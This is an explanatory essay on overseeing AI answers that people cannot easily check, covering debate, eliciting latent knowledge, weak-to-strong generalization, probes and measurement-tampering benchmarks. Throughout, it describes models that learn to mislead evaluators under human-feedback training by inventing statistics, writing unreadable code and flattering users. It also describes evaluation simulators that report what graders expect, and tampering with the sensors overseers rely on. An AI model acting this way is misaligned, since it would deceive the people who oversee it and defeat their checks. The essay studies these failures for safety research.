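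Experiments can settle claims about the physical world that no argument can. The building office can load a deck with sandbags that weigh as much as thirty guests. This costs money, but the office doesn't have to test all 100 designs. In world B, nine of the 90 designs that the AI called safe are unsafe. If the office builds and loads ten of those 90 at random, it has a 67% chance of seeing at least one collapse. In world A it would see none. This test doesn't show whether a deck will still hold after ten winters of rain.

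### Debate

Many claims have no short proof that a person could check. A chess player may be right that White can force a win, but White's answers to every possible defence could fill more pages than anyone could read. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AIs argue over such claims in front of a judge. One AI claims that White wins and names a move, the other names the best reply it can find, and they continue until the game is over. The judge looks only at the final position. If White can force a win, the first AI has an answer to every reply; otherwise, the second AI can prevent the win.

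The same method works for claims that aren't about games. One AI breaks its claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they need, to describe which questions this method can settle. A judge with limited time who hears only one AI can settle questions in the class NP, where every true claim has a short proof that can be checked quickly. If two AIs debate, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP. This result assumes that both AIs play perfectly and that the judge evaluates the last step correctly.

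Perfect play is a lot to assume. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes, and a dishonest AI claims that x is prime. It divides the possible smaller factors into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that there is no factor in it. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest AI can show with a standard test that x isn't prime, but to say which claim is false it would have to factor x, which neither AI can do. If it has to pick one to dispute, it will pick a true one 99 times in 100 and lose. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. (In this example the judge could simply run the test too. The worry is about arguments with the same structure and no such shortcut.)

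*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a remedy. The second AI gives a probability that each claim is true, here 99%, instead of having to locate the error. The first AI must then show that one of these estimates is wrong. It can't do better than 99%, because it doesn't know where the false claim is either. A hundred claims at 99% each contain one false claim on average, and x is prime only if none is false, so the estimates give the judge reason to doubt that x is prime. If the first AI hides an error in the same way in the next round, the estimate is off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of smaller claims, or one in 10,000 here.

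The resulting guarantee is that an honest AI can win using about as much computation as its opponent. This assumes stability, which roughly means that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. A 100-step argument that fails if any one step is wrong is not stable. An honest AI defending a true claim would therefore need a more stable argument, which may not exist.

Experiments with real judges have had more mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two language models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judge wasn't given. Weaker models acting as judges chose the right answer 76% of the time with a debate, compared with 48% without one. Human judges did so 88% of the time, compared with 60%. These gains are large, but the judges could have understood the story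 if they had been given it, and the debaters could quote from it.

An overseer of a superhuman AI may have the same information as the AI and still be unable to follow its reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) came closer to this situation by including mathematics and coding questions where the judge was weaker than the debaters but had the same information. On tasks like these, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. The models in both experiments are far behind those of 2026, and stronger debaters could make debate either more helpful or more misleading.

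### Four classes of task

How hard a question is for people and how hard its answer is to check are separate matters. Here is a classification by checking alone:

| Class | How the overseer learns S | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable now | A cheap and reliable check already exists | The factors of a huge number; a theorem with a Lean proof and a short formal statement | The statement may not mean what the reader thinks |
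| Checkable at a cost | Expert review, testing or an experiment | A long proof without a Lean version; whether a deck holds thirty guests today | The overseer can afford to check only some answers, and reviewers make mistakes |
| Checkable later | Waiting for the event | Whether the deck still holds after ten winters | The truth may arrive after the decision |
| Not checkable | No available method | Whether a design that nobody built would have lasted longer | Only proxies for S remain |

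Claims can move between these classes. Until November 2026, checking Helfgott's proof took great effort, but now it can be done by running a program. Better formalisation will probably do the same for much of mathematics.

Waiting to see the outcome will do little to help people check strategic advice. If an AI recommends that a town merge its two schools, and the town does so, nobody will ever see how the pupils would have done in separate schools. Towns that kept their schools apart offer some evidence, but they differ in other ways, and someone has to judge how much those differences matter. If the claim is about the next hundred years, the people who need the answer will also not live to see the outcome.

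A single message often contains claims from several classes. In a report on the homeowner's deck, an AI might calculate the load on each beam, state the strength of the timber, predict how fast it will rot and recommend this design over a cheaper one. The homeowner can redo the arithmetic tonight and pay a laboratory to test the timber. The prediction about rot will take years to check. If they never build the cheaper deck, they can't find out whether the recommendation was right.

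## What does an AI learn when the reward is the evaluator's best guess?

When nobody can check a claim, an overseer training an AI on it has to reward the answer that looks right. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked what an AI would learn from such rewards and how to train it to report facts its overseers can't see.

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's machinery in ways too complicated for the owner to follow, and the owner watches the diamond through a camera. The AI uses a *predictor* to forecast what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. It then picks a sequence whose video the owner would like. Some of those videos show the real diamond, but others show a fake left by a thief or come from a camera the thief has tampered with.

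A predictor that correctly forecasts what a camera will show after someone tampers with it must in some sense represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge. To extract it, the owner adds a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The owner trains the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and a person can tell what happened from the video and the actions.

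Two very different reporters would get all the easy cases right. The *direct translator* finds where the diamond is according to the predictor and states it in human terms. For example, the predictor might track what is at every point in space, while the owner thinks in terms of "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. If a thief leaves a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

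Since both reporters give the same answers in training, they earn the same reward, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce. If the owner mislabels a case, the human simulator scores higher because it copies the mistake. More cameras would make the owner harder to fool, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than an AI can find ways around them. They wanted a training method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could describe one plausible failure. This standard is demanding, and it doesn't show how often the failure would happen.

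### Drawing what the reward can depend on

Friedl and colleagues made the problem precise with *causal influence diagrams*, drawings of what affects what. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards. Arrows into a decision show what the AI can see when it decides, and arrows into the reward show what determines the reward.

In their main example, an AI receives a weather report with readings of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. The arrows are:

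sunshine → readings

readings, question → answer

readings, question, answer → reward

Sunshine affects the readings, so the AI can often infer it, for instance from a warm, dry day. But there is no arrow from sunshine to the reward, because the developers can't base a reward on something they haven't observed. Sunshine is *latent* for them, since the report contains no measurement of it.

A fact can be latent even for someone who has all the AI's data. In another example, a drone sends its developers the same laser measurements it steers by. The drone may be able to work out the shapes of nearby objects from these measurements, but the developers can't.

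If the developers want to train the AI on questions about sunshine anyway, someone has to guess the answer. Friedl and colleagues call whoever does this the evaluator, which could be a person, a panel or another AI. The evaluator's guess is the judgement J, and the AI earns 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise:

readings → evaluator's guess → reward

The theorems are about *robustly capable* AIs, which find the best policy under every change of circumstances considered. Suppose the wind gauge jams at "no wind", and the developers score the AI against a second weather station. A robustly capable AI that learned of the fault would stop repeating the gauge's reading and estimate the wind from whatever else it knew. No real system is this good, so the theorems describe a limit that training might approach.

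### When rewards favour the truth

Theorem 4.1 is the encouraging result that an honest AI is also truthful if it is capable enough and its observations settle the question. The proof builds on earlier work by two of the co-authors, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who showed that an AI whose decisions stay close to optimal when circumstances change in many ways must have a nearly accurate causal model of its environment. As the AI's decisions improve, the probability it gives to the true answer approaches 100%, and once this passes 50% the truth is its best guess.

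The theorem covers almost all environments with one decision and one reward, provided two further conditions hold. The best policy must depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the AI could do well without learning about it. The AI's answers also must not change the environment. A weather reporter meets this condition, but an AI that operates a vault does not, because it affects where the diamond is. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they do not address how to translate between the predictor's concepts and the owner's.

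Under these conditions, developers who reward true answers also reward honest ones, because an AI that isn't sure of the truth still does best by giving its best guess.

Evaluators make mistakes, and the effect on the AI depends on whether it can predict them. In the deck example, half the designs are safe. Suppose the AI can tell exactly which ones, while the overseer judges 80% correctly. If the overseer's mistakes are random, the AI can't predict them, so no policy does better than telling the truth, which matches the overseer's verdict 80% of the time. Training therefore favours an AI whose answers carry the full 1 bit of information about whether a design is safe, even though a fifth of the labels are wrong.

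Now suppose a fifth of the designs have curved frames, and the overseer gets all of these wrong, calling safe ones unsafe and unsafe ones safe. Telling the truth still earns 80% of the reward, but an AI that has noticed the pattern can earn 100% by predicting each verdict and reporting it. If half of the curved designs are safe too, its answers carry 0.278 bits about the decks and give the overseer no new information.

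Friedl and colleagues call a mistake *learnable* if the AI's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. By their Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable AI is an *evaluation simulator*. It gives the answer it expects the evaluator to accept, even when it believes a different one. This follows almost directly from rewarding the AI for matching the evaluator.

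"Every" is accurate only if the AI is a perfect optimiser. If learnable mistakes affect one design in a thousand, an AI that always tells the truth earns 99.9% of the available reward, and real training may never stop it from telling the truth about the affected designs.

Real evaluators make systematic mistakes. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examined people's verdicts on whether long answers were faithful. Under the strict definition, one unfaithful sentence makes the whole answer unfaithful, but people's overall verdicts resembled the average of the sentence scores more than the lowest score. Five AI judges scored the sentences, and the pattern held with all five on two of the four benchmarks and with three of the five on the other two. An AI trained on such verdicts could learn that one false sentence among nineteen true ones lowers its reward only slightly, although the study did not test this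 by training one.

Evaluators also tend to prefer answers that agree with what the user already believes, according to research reviewed in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). The paper also recounts how OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

### Perfect feedback in training

Training only on questions that the evaluator always gets right may not be enough to avoid the problem. Theorem 5.2 shows why, and Friedl and colleagues illustrate it with an AI that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer supplies training labels that are all true. The developers then use the AI on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

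Imagine a function that adds up a list of numbers. If it crashes on an empty list, the engineer notices, and both an honest AI and an evaluation simulator learn to call it incorrect. Suppose another version gives a wrong total only when the sum exceeds 2,147,483,647, the largest number its integer type can hold, and the engineer misses this. If both AIs find the fault, the honest AI calls the function incorrect, while the evaluation simulator predicts that the engineer will miss the fault and calls the function correct.

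Here is how the two policies compare if the developers use the AI on 100 hard pieces of code, of which 50 are faulty and the engineer would approve all 100:

| | Honest AI | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the engineer in training | 100% | 100% |
| Hard code labelled correct | 50 | 100 |
| True answers on hard code | 100% | 50% |
| Matches the engineer on hard code | 50% | 100% |
| Information about the hard code, bits per answer | 1 | 0 |

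If the developers ask the engineer to grade the answers on the hard code, the evaluation simulator looks perfect and the honest AI looks no better than a coin toss. Training on those grades then introduces learnable mistakes, and Theorem 5.1 applies.

Under the theorem, a training method may produce an evaluation simulator if three conditions hold: the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, it makes mistakes in some situation outside training, and the method is *indifferent* between robustly capable AIs, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and giving the answer the evaluator would accept. The same policies are best for both goals throughout training, so an AI with either goal passes, and more examples of the same kind would not show which goal it has.

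Economists can design rules that make honesty the best strategy in some settings. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the winner gets the object and pays for it. But an AI in everyday use gets no reward for each answer, so its honesty there depends on what it learned in training.

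The problem disappears if the evaluator never makes mistakes. For example, an AI that predicts whether two proposed factors will pass a multiplication check is also predicting whether they are the factors. The problem is harder to avoid when evaluators see only part of what happened. For that case, the theoretical paper *When Your AIs Deceive You* identified deception as one of two ways training on human feedback can fail.

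### Models trained on human approval

The best-known experiment on this subject, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a language model more correct or only more convincing. In RLHF, developers usually collect people's ratings, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model.

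They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. One version used a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and another used a general reward model trained on users' preferences between chatbots. In the programming task, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

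The researchers then had 35 people judge the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators had the passage and could run the programs, and they earned more for correct judgements. In all three cases training raised approval but barely changed how often the model was right:

| Task | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
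|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They tried at least as hard after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

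The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and kept its arguments consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. In one case its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often.

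Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code for the reading task (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The code cut each passage to 482 tokens before giving it to the model. They used GPT-4o to check the examples and estimated that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The code didn't give the reward models the passage at all. When they ran the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

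They then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage made a large difference. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or correct the other two experiments.

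In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defended the design, writing that popular training software commonly shortens inputs and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long article. The second point is a reasonable description of evaluators, but a model that can't see the relevant part of the story doesn't know more than its overseer. The reading experiment therefore shows that a model will learn to persuade when it has no way to know the right answer and the reward doesn't depend on correctness. It can't show that training makes a model hide what it knows.

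The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Even so, Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also don't dispute the general danger, and note that companies have already produced misleading models by training on user feedback. Fluri also co-wrote a call for higher standards of evidence in research on misaligned AI (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026, in *Position*).

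Liang and colleagues' simulated shop is better evidence that training on approval can make a model misreport what it knows, because the assistant had the facts about each product. After training on human feedback, more than 80% of its responses got the top rating, a 48% increase. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to give a false impression.

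### What could favour an honest AI

Theorem 5.2 establishes that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but not how likely this is. The theorem would hold whether a method produced one in every run or only once in a million runs. It also applies only to methods with no bias for or against evaluation simulators, and real training methods have biases.

Christiano and colleagues themselves found it plausible that the reporter would learn to answer honestly by default. The predictor must already represent what is happening in the vault, so the simplest way to answer questions may be to translate that representation. Simulating a person would also require a model of how that person draws conclusions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and experiments in which strong models trained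 on a weaker model's labels avoided some, but not all, of its errors. However, language models learn from human writing, which contains a great deal about people's beliefs and mistakes, so simulating a person may be nearly as easy for them as answering honestly.

A preference for simple patterns helps most when mistakes are random. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested this by training small models on text in which half the answers to mathematics problems were wrong. When the errors were random, models with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer and spread the rest over the possible errors. When all the errors followed one coherent false rule, models with 3.5 million parameters assigned 47.9% to the correct answer, so they had no preference for the truth. The models were trained to predict text, without an evaluator,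 but the result fits the distinction between random and learnable mistakes.

Harris and colleagues tried to make use of learnable mistakes by describing the evaluator to the model during training. In one test, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. It earned a reward of 1 for spotting a wrong answer and s for wrongly agreeing, where s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and represented how suggestible the evaluator was. Each prompt stated the evaluator's suggestibility. After training, the researchers told the model that the evaluator was not suggestible at all, a setting it had never seen.

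The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers and had an overall accuracy of 73.8%, compared with 47.9% and 51.5% for a model trained without the descriptions. The improvement was unreliable, since in three of the nine training runs the model kept the original model's habit of agreeing. The test was also fairly easy, because telling the truth earned more reward than agreeing whenever s was below 1, so the model had already seen evaluators who rewarded the truth. The researchers also knew exactly how their evaluator went wrong, whereas an overseer of a more knowledgeable AI often can't describe the mistakes that matter.

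Developers could also base feedback on what happens inside the model. The impossibility result covers training that depends only on an AI's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest future research on feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings. If such a method could reveal what the AI believes, developers could reward answers that match those beliefs, even when they don't know the truth.

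Early evidence on reading beliefs this way is mixed. Wen and colleagues tested a *probe*, a small program that detects signs of falsehood in a model's internal activity. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code. On the models trained with human feedback, the probe did little better than guessing. This may be because these small models didn't know their answers were wrong, which would leave no hidden knowledge to find. Using a probe as a source of reward would also make it part of the evaluator, and an AI could then get more reward by learning when the probe makes mistakes.

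## Do results on questions with known answers carry over to the rest?

Overseers who can't check every answer can usually check some. They can keep those questions out of training, test the AI on them, and assume it does about as well on the rest. These questions are called *held-out verifiable cases*. The overseer knows both the true state S and the message M for each one, so they can compute both measures of informativeness. But the results are evidence about the other questions only if something links the two groups.

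Suppose the building office has 1,000 designs to assess. Published engineering tables show whether 300 of them are safe, because they follow standard patterns. The other 700 have unusual shapes, and only a load test would show whether they are safe. The AI is right about 294 of the 300 standard designs, or 98%. Its accuracy over all 1,000 could be anywhere from 29.4%, if it is wrong about every unusual design, to 99.4%, if it is right about every one. The office can't narrow this range by checking more standard designs, because it has already checked all 300.

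The range is just as wide in bits. If half the designs in each group are safe and the AI's mistakes fall evenly on safe and unsafe ones, its answers carry 0.859 bits per standard design. The average over all 1,000 designs is then between 0.258 and 0.958 bits. An AI that answered at random on the unusual designs would average only 0.258 bits, even though it would be right on 64.4% of all designs.

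If the office assumes that the AI is right about at least 80% of the unusual designs, the lower limit on accuracy rises from 29.4% to 85.4%. However, the 300 results don't support that assumption.

A random sample would support an estimate of the AI's overall accuracy. Suppose the office picks 100 of the 700 unusual designs at random, builds and loads them all, and finds that the AI was right about 80. The estimate of overall accuracy is then 85.4%, give or take 5.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the office instead picks the 100 designs that are cheapest to build, it has again chosen cases because they can be checked, and the AI may do better or worse on the expensive ones.

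Sampling also can't help with questions that nobody can answer, however much they spend. If these make up a tenth of the total, that tenth stays unknown no matter how many decks the office loads.

### Correcting cheap judgements with a few true labels

Load tests are expensive, while an AI reviewer can judge thousands of answers cheaply, with some mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine the two. Let f(X) be 1 if the reviewer approves an answer and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the answer is really correct. The office has the reviewer's verdict on N answers and both the verdict and the truth on a further n. It estimates the AI's accuracy as

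(1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

where X̃ marks the answers whose truth is unknown. The left-hand term is the reviewer's approval rate on the large set. The term subtracted from it, called the *rectifier*, is how far the reviewer overrates answers on the set with known truth.

Suppose the reviewer approves 92% of 10,000 answers. The office picks another 200 at random and tests them. The reviewer approved 186 of these, but only 170 were correct, so the reviewer overrates the AI by 8 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 84%. Its 95% confidence interval is

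estimate ± 1.96 √(σ²(f−Y)/n + σ²(f)/N)

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. Since N is large, the width depends mostly on how erratic the reviewer's mistakes are. Here is the margin for reviewers of different quality, with the AI right about 170 of the 200 tested designs each time:

| Method | Reviewer's mistakes on the 200 tested designs | Margin, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
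| Load tests alone | – | ±4.9 |
| Load tests and a very good reviewer | 4 | ±2.1 |
| Load tests and the reviewer above | 20 | ±4.3 |
| Load tests and a poor reviewer | 60 | ±7.6 |

With the very good reviewer, 200 load tests give the precision that would otherwise take about 1,100, but using the poor reviewer's reviews gives a wider interval than ignoring them. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) presents a version that adapts to the quality of the predictions, so that a bad reviewer no longer makes the interval wider.

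The method makes no assumptions about how the reviewer works, but it does assume that nobody trained the reviewer on the tested answers and, in its basic form, that the tested and untested answers are random draws from the same population. If the office load-tests only standard designs, and the reviewer never errs on those, the rectifier is zero. The office will report 92% with a narrow margin, whatever mistakes the reviewer makes on unusual designs. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some cases where the two populations differ, but reweighting can't correct for a kind of design that has no true labels.

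The office can estimate the information in the AI's answers in the same way. It needs the proportion of designs that are safe and called safe, safe and called unsafe, and so on. Each proportion is an average, so the office can correct its estimate using a few true labels.

### Non-experts with a capable assistant

When overseers can't draw a random sample, they have to argue that good results on checkable questions tend to carry over to the rest. Researchers test such arguments on questions whose answers they know, hiding some of the answers from whoever plays the overseer. This means somebody could check even the "uncheckable" questions in these experiments.

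Ajeya Cotra proposed one such design, *sandwiching*, in 2021. Researchers choose a task where a model knows more than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the experts then grade the result. The non-experts represent humanity supervising a superhuman AI, when there will be no experts who can check the answers.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, carried out a simplified version in which an answer key replaced the experts. Participants chatted with an assistant that often made mistakes. One group answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, which range from school to professional level. The other had five minutes to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, from a benchmark called QuALITY. Their accuracy was:

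| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone. On the exam questions, they learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On the stories, they asked it for quotations and looked them up, which let them partly check the answers to hard questions.

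They were less good at knowing when they were right. Average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, and people went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. When the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. An overseer without an answer key could not detect this overconfidence.

The experiment was also easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues doubt that this feedback taught participants anything about later questions, and accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves. Still, oversight is hard largely because people must decide without feedback whether a method is reliable enough. The researchers also dropped one participant from each group of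 five for scoring too well alone (84% and 89%) to need the model, which left four people and 100 questions per condition. And multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had already learned a good deal about this kind of task from human writing.

### Weak models as supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human overseer with a small language model. They trained the small model on true answers and had it label new questions. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. A second copy of the large model, trained on true answers, gave an estimate of the best it could do. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

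(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on the small model's labels, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the copy trained on true answers. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the large model has recovered half the gap between supervisor and ceiling. It would recover none of the gap if it only reproduced the small model's answers.

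Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. Across 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 trained by a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors but could recover over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. When predicting which of several chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Developers use such predictions as rewards, so the poorest result came on the task closest to ordinary training.

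Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. For the largest gap between models, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method helps when the student's own predictions are more accurate than its supervisor's labels. It made results worse on some datasets, and the researchers could identify those datasets only because they had the true answers.

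The students picked up some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training data. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that peak also requires true answers.

More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones. But this may be because a small model's mistakes are hard for a large model to imitate. Human mistakes could be much easier to imitate, which Burns and colleagues list as a major difference between their experiments and the superhuman case. They also point out that their large models had read text by people who could do these tasks. An AI's superhuman knowledge wouldn't appear in anyone's writing, so it may be harder to draw out.

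*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds on the student's error and traces the main limitations to the weak supervisor and the training objective. For good results, the supervisor must be well calibrated as well as accurate, and the student must not train on the supervisor's labels for too long.

Supervisors can also become unreliable when the questions change. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) addresses this by using several weak supervisors and having the student learn how much weight to give each one as it trains. The student starts with the questions on which all the supervisors agree. It usually ended up giving the most weight to the best supervisor, without being told which one that was. But the supervisors will also agree on questions where they all make the same mistake.

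*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested reinforcement learning with few examples, with noisy rewards and with rewards that needed no answer key. In models that went on to do well on new questions, training reward and test performance rose together for a long time. Models whose reward quickly reached its maximum had memorised their training examples. A reward that reaches its maximum quickly may therefore be a warning sign. An overseer can watch for it without knowing any true answers, although researchers needed true answers to discover what it meant.

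### From easy questions to hard ones

A human overseer may be able to label easy questions well but not hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked whether training on only the easy questions is enough. They sorted questions by seven measures of hardness, such as the school grade they were written for. On hard questions, models trained on easy questions often did as well as models trained on correctly labeled hard questions. Collecting easy data could be better even for someone who cares only about hard questions, because labels for hard questions cost more and contain more errors.

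*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) used easy questions to train an evaluator. It then used the evaluator's scores on answers to harder questions to pick the best of several answers or as a reward in training. This approach assumes that skill at judging answers carries over to harder questions more readily than skill at producing them. It also assumes that the human labels on the easy questions are good, and it uses no human labels on the hard ones.

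Newer results are less favourable. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) divided the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, using a statistical method from educational testing to infer how hard each question was from which models answered it correctly. Generalisation fell significantly as the gap between training and test levels grew, whether the test questions were harder or easier than the training questions, and for models of every family and size tested. This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues outright, since a broad split into easy and hard can hide what happens at the extremes, but an overseer of a superhuman AI would be working at those extremes. The overseer also couldn't place the hardest questions on this scale, because that requires knowing which answers were right.

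Hard questions can also differ from easy ones in form. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on simpler instances of planning tasks, and nearly every training method improved their performance on more complex instances. When tasks required the same procedure but were represented differently, performance barely improved or got worse. An AI that has learned to add up loads from a table might not do it as well from a builder's letter describing the same deck.

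These experiments all use easy questions to represent the ones people can label and hard questions to represent the ones they can't. But the hard questions came from benchmarks with answer keys, so someone could still answer them.

### Answers inside the model

A model can give wrong answers in some circumstances while still representing the right ones internally. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately built models like this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. The models answered correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" but followed a false rule when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob's rule was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so the model accepted 31 + 24 = 65 and rejected 55.

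The researchers trained probes on the models' internal activity while the models answered as Alice, using only the easiest quarter of the questions. They then tested the probes on the hardest quarter, with the models answering as Bob. Bob's answers represent those of an AI whose statements no longer track the truth, and the hard questions represent ones that its overseers can't check.

The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained to follow Bob's answers reached 0.53, and probes trained on Alice's correct answers reached 0.87. The best kind of probe reached 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it closed 89% of the gap.

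This worked even though the probe could have learned to track either the truth or the answer the model was about to give, since the two were always the same in the training data, where the model answered as Alice. When the model answered as Bob, probes on the middle layers mostly still tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's upcoming answer. To choose a layer, Mallen and colleagues took the earliest one whose probe did nearly as well as the best on the training questions. This rule doesn't require knowing the answers to the hard questions.

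They also trained an alarm on the probes' outputs for Alice's easy questions, so that it would flag unusual outputs. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The alarm worked less well on the datasets where the model had barely learned Bob's rule, which suggests that it was detecting more than the different names in the questions.

Good evidence shows that a short burst of extra training can leave a model's knowledge intact and readable. However, these models had learned the facts before being taught Bob's rule, and most of the training adjusted them only lightly. When training changed all the weights instead, the best probe's recovery fell from 76% to 69%. An AI that learned to misreport throughout its training might represent facts quite differently.

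Later experiments have tried other ways of getting at hidden knowledge. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever using the word. They recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a second personality into the same model to report on the model's knowledge. A secret word is a convenient test because the researchers can recognise success immediately, which an overseer looking for an unknown fact can't do.

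### When the measurements themselves are false

An AI's actions sometimes cause the overseer's instruments to give wrong readings. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four sets of examples for studying this. One set consists of short computer programs based on the vault and diamond of Christiano and colleagues. A list called "vault" holds a diamond, and other code then adds, removes or replaces items. Three measurements check for the diamond: how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the printed description mentions a diamond.

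In one example, the code overwrites the shine reading and the description, then removes the diamond but leaves a rock of the same hardness, so all three measurements are positive. The task is to distinguish such fake positives from cases where the diamond is really there.

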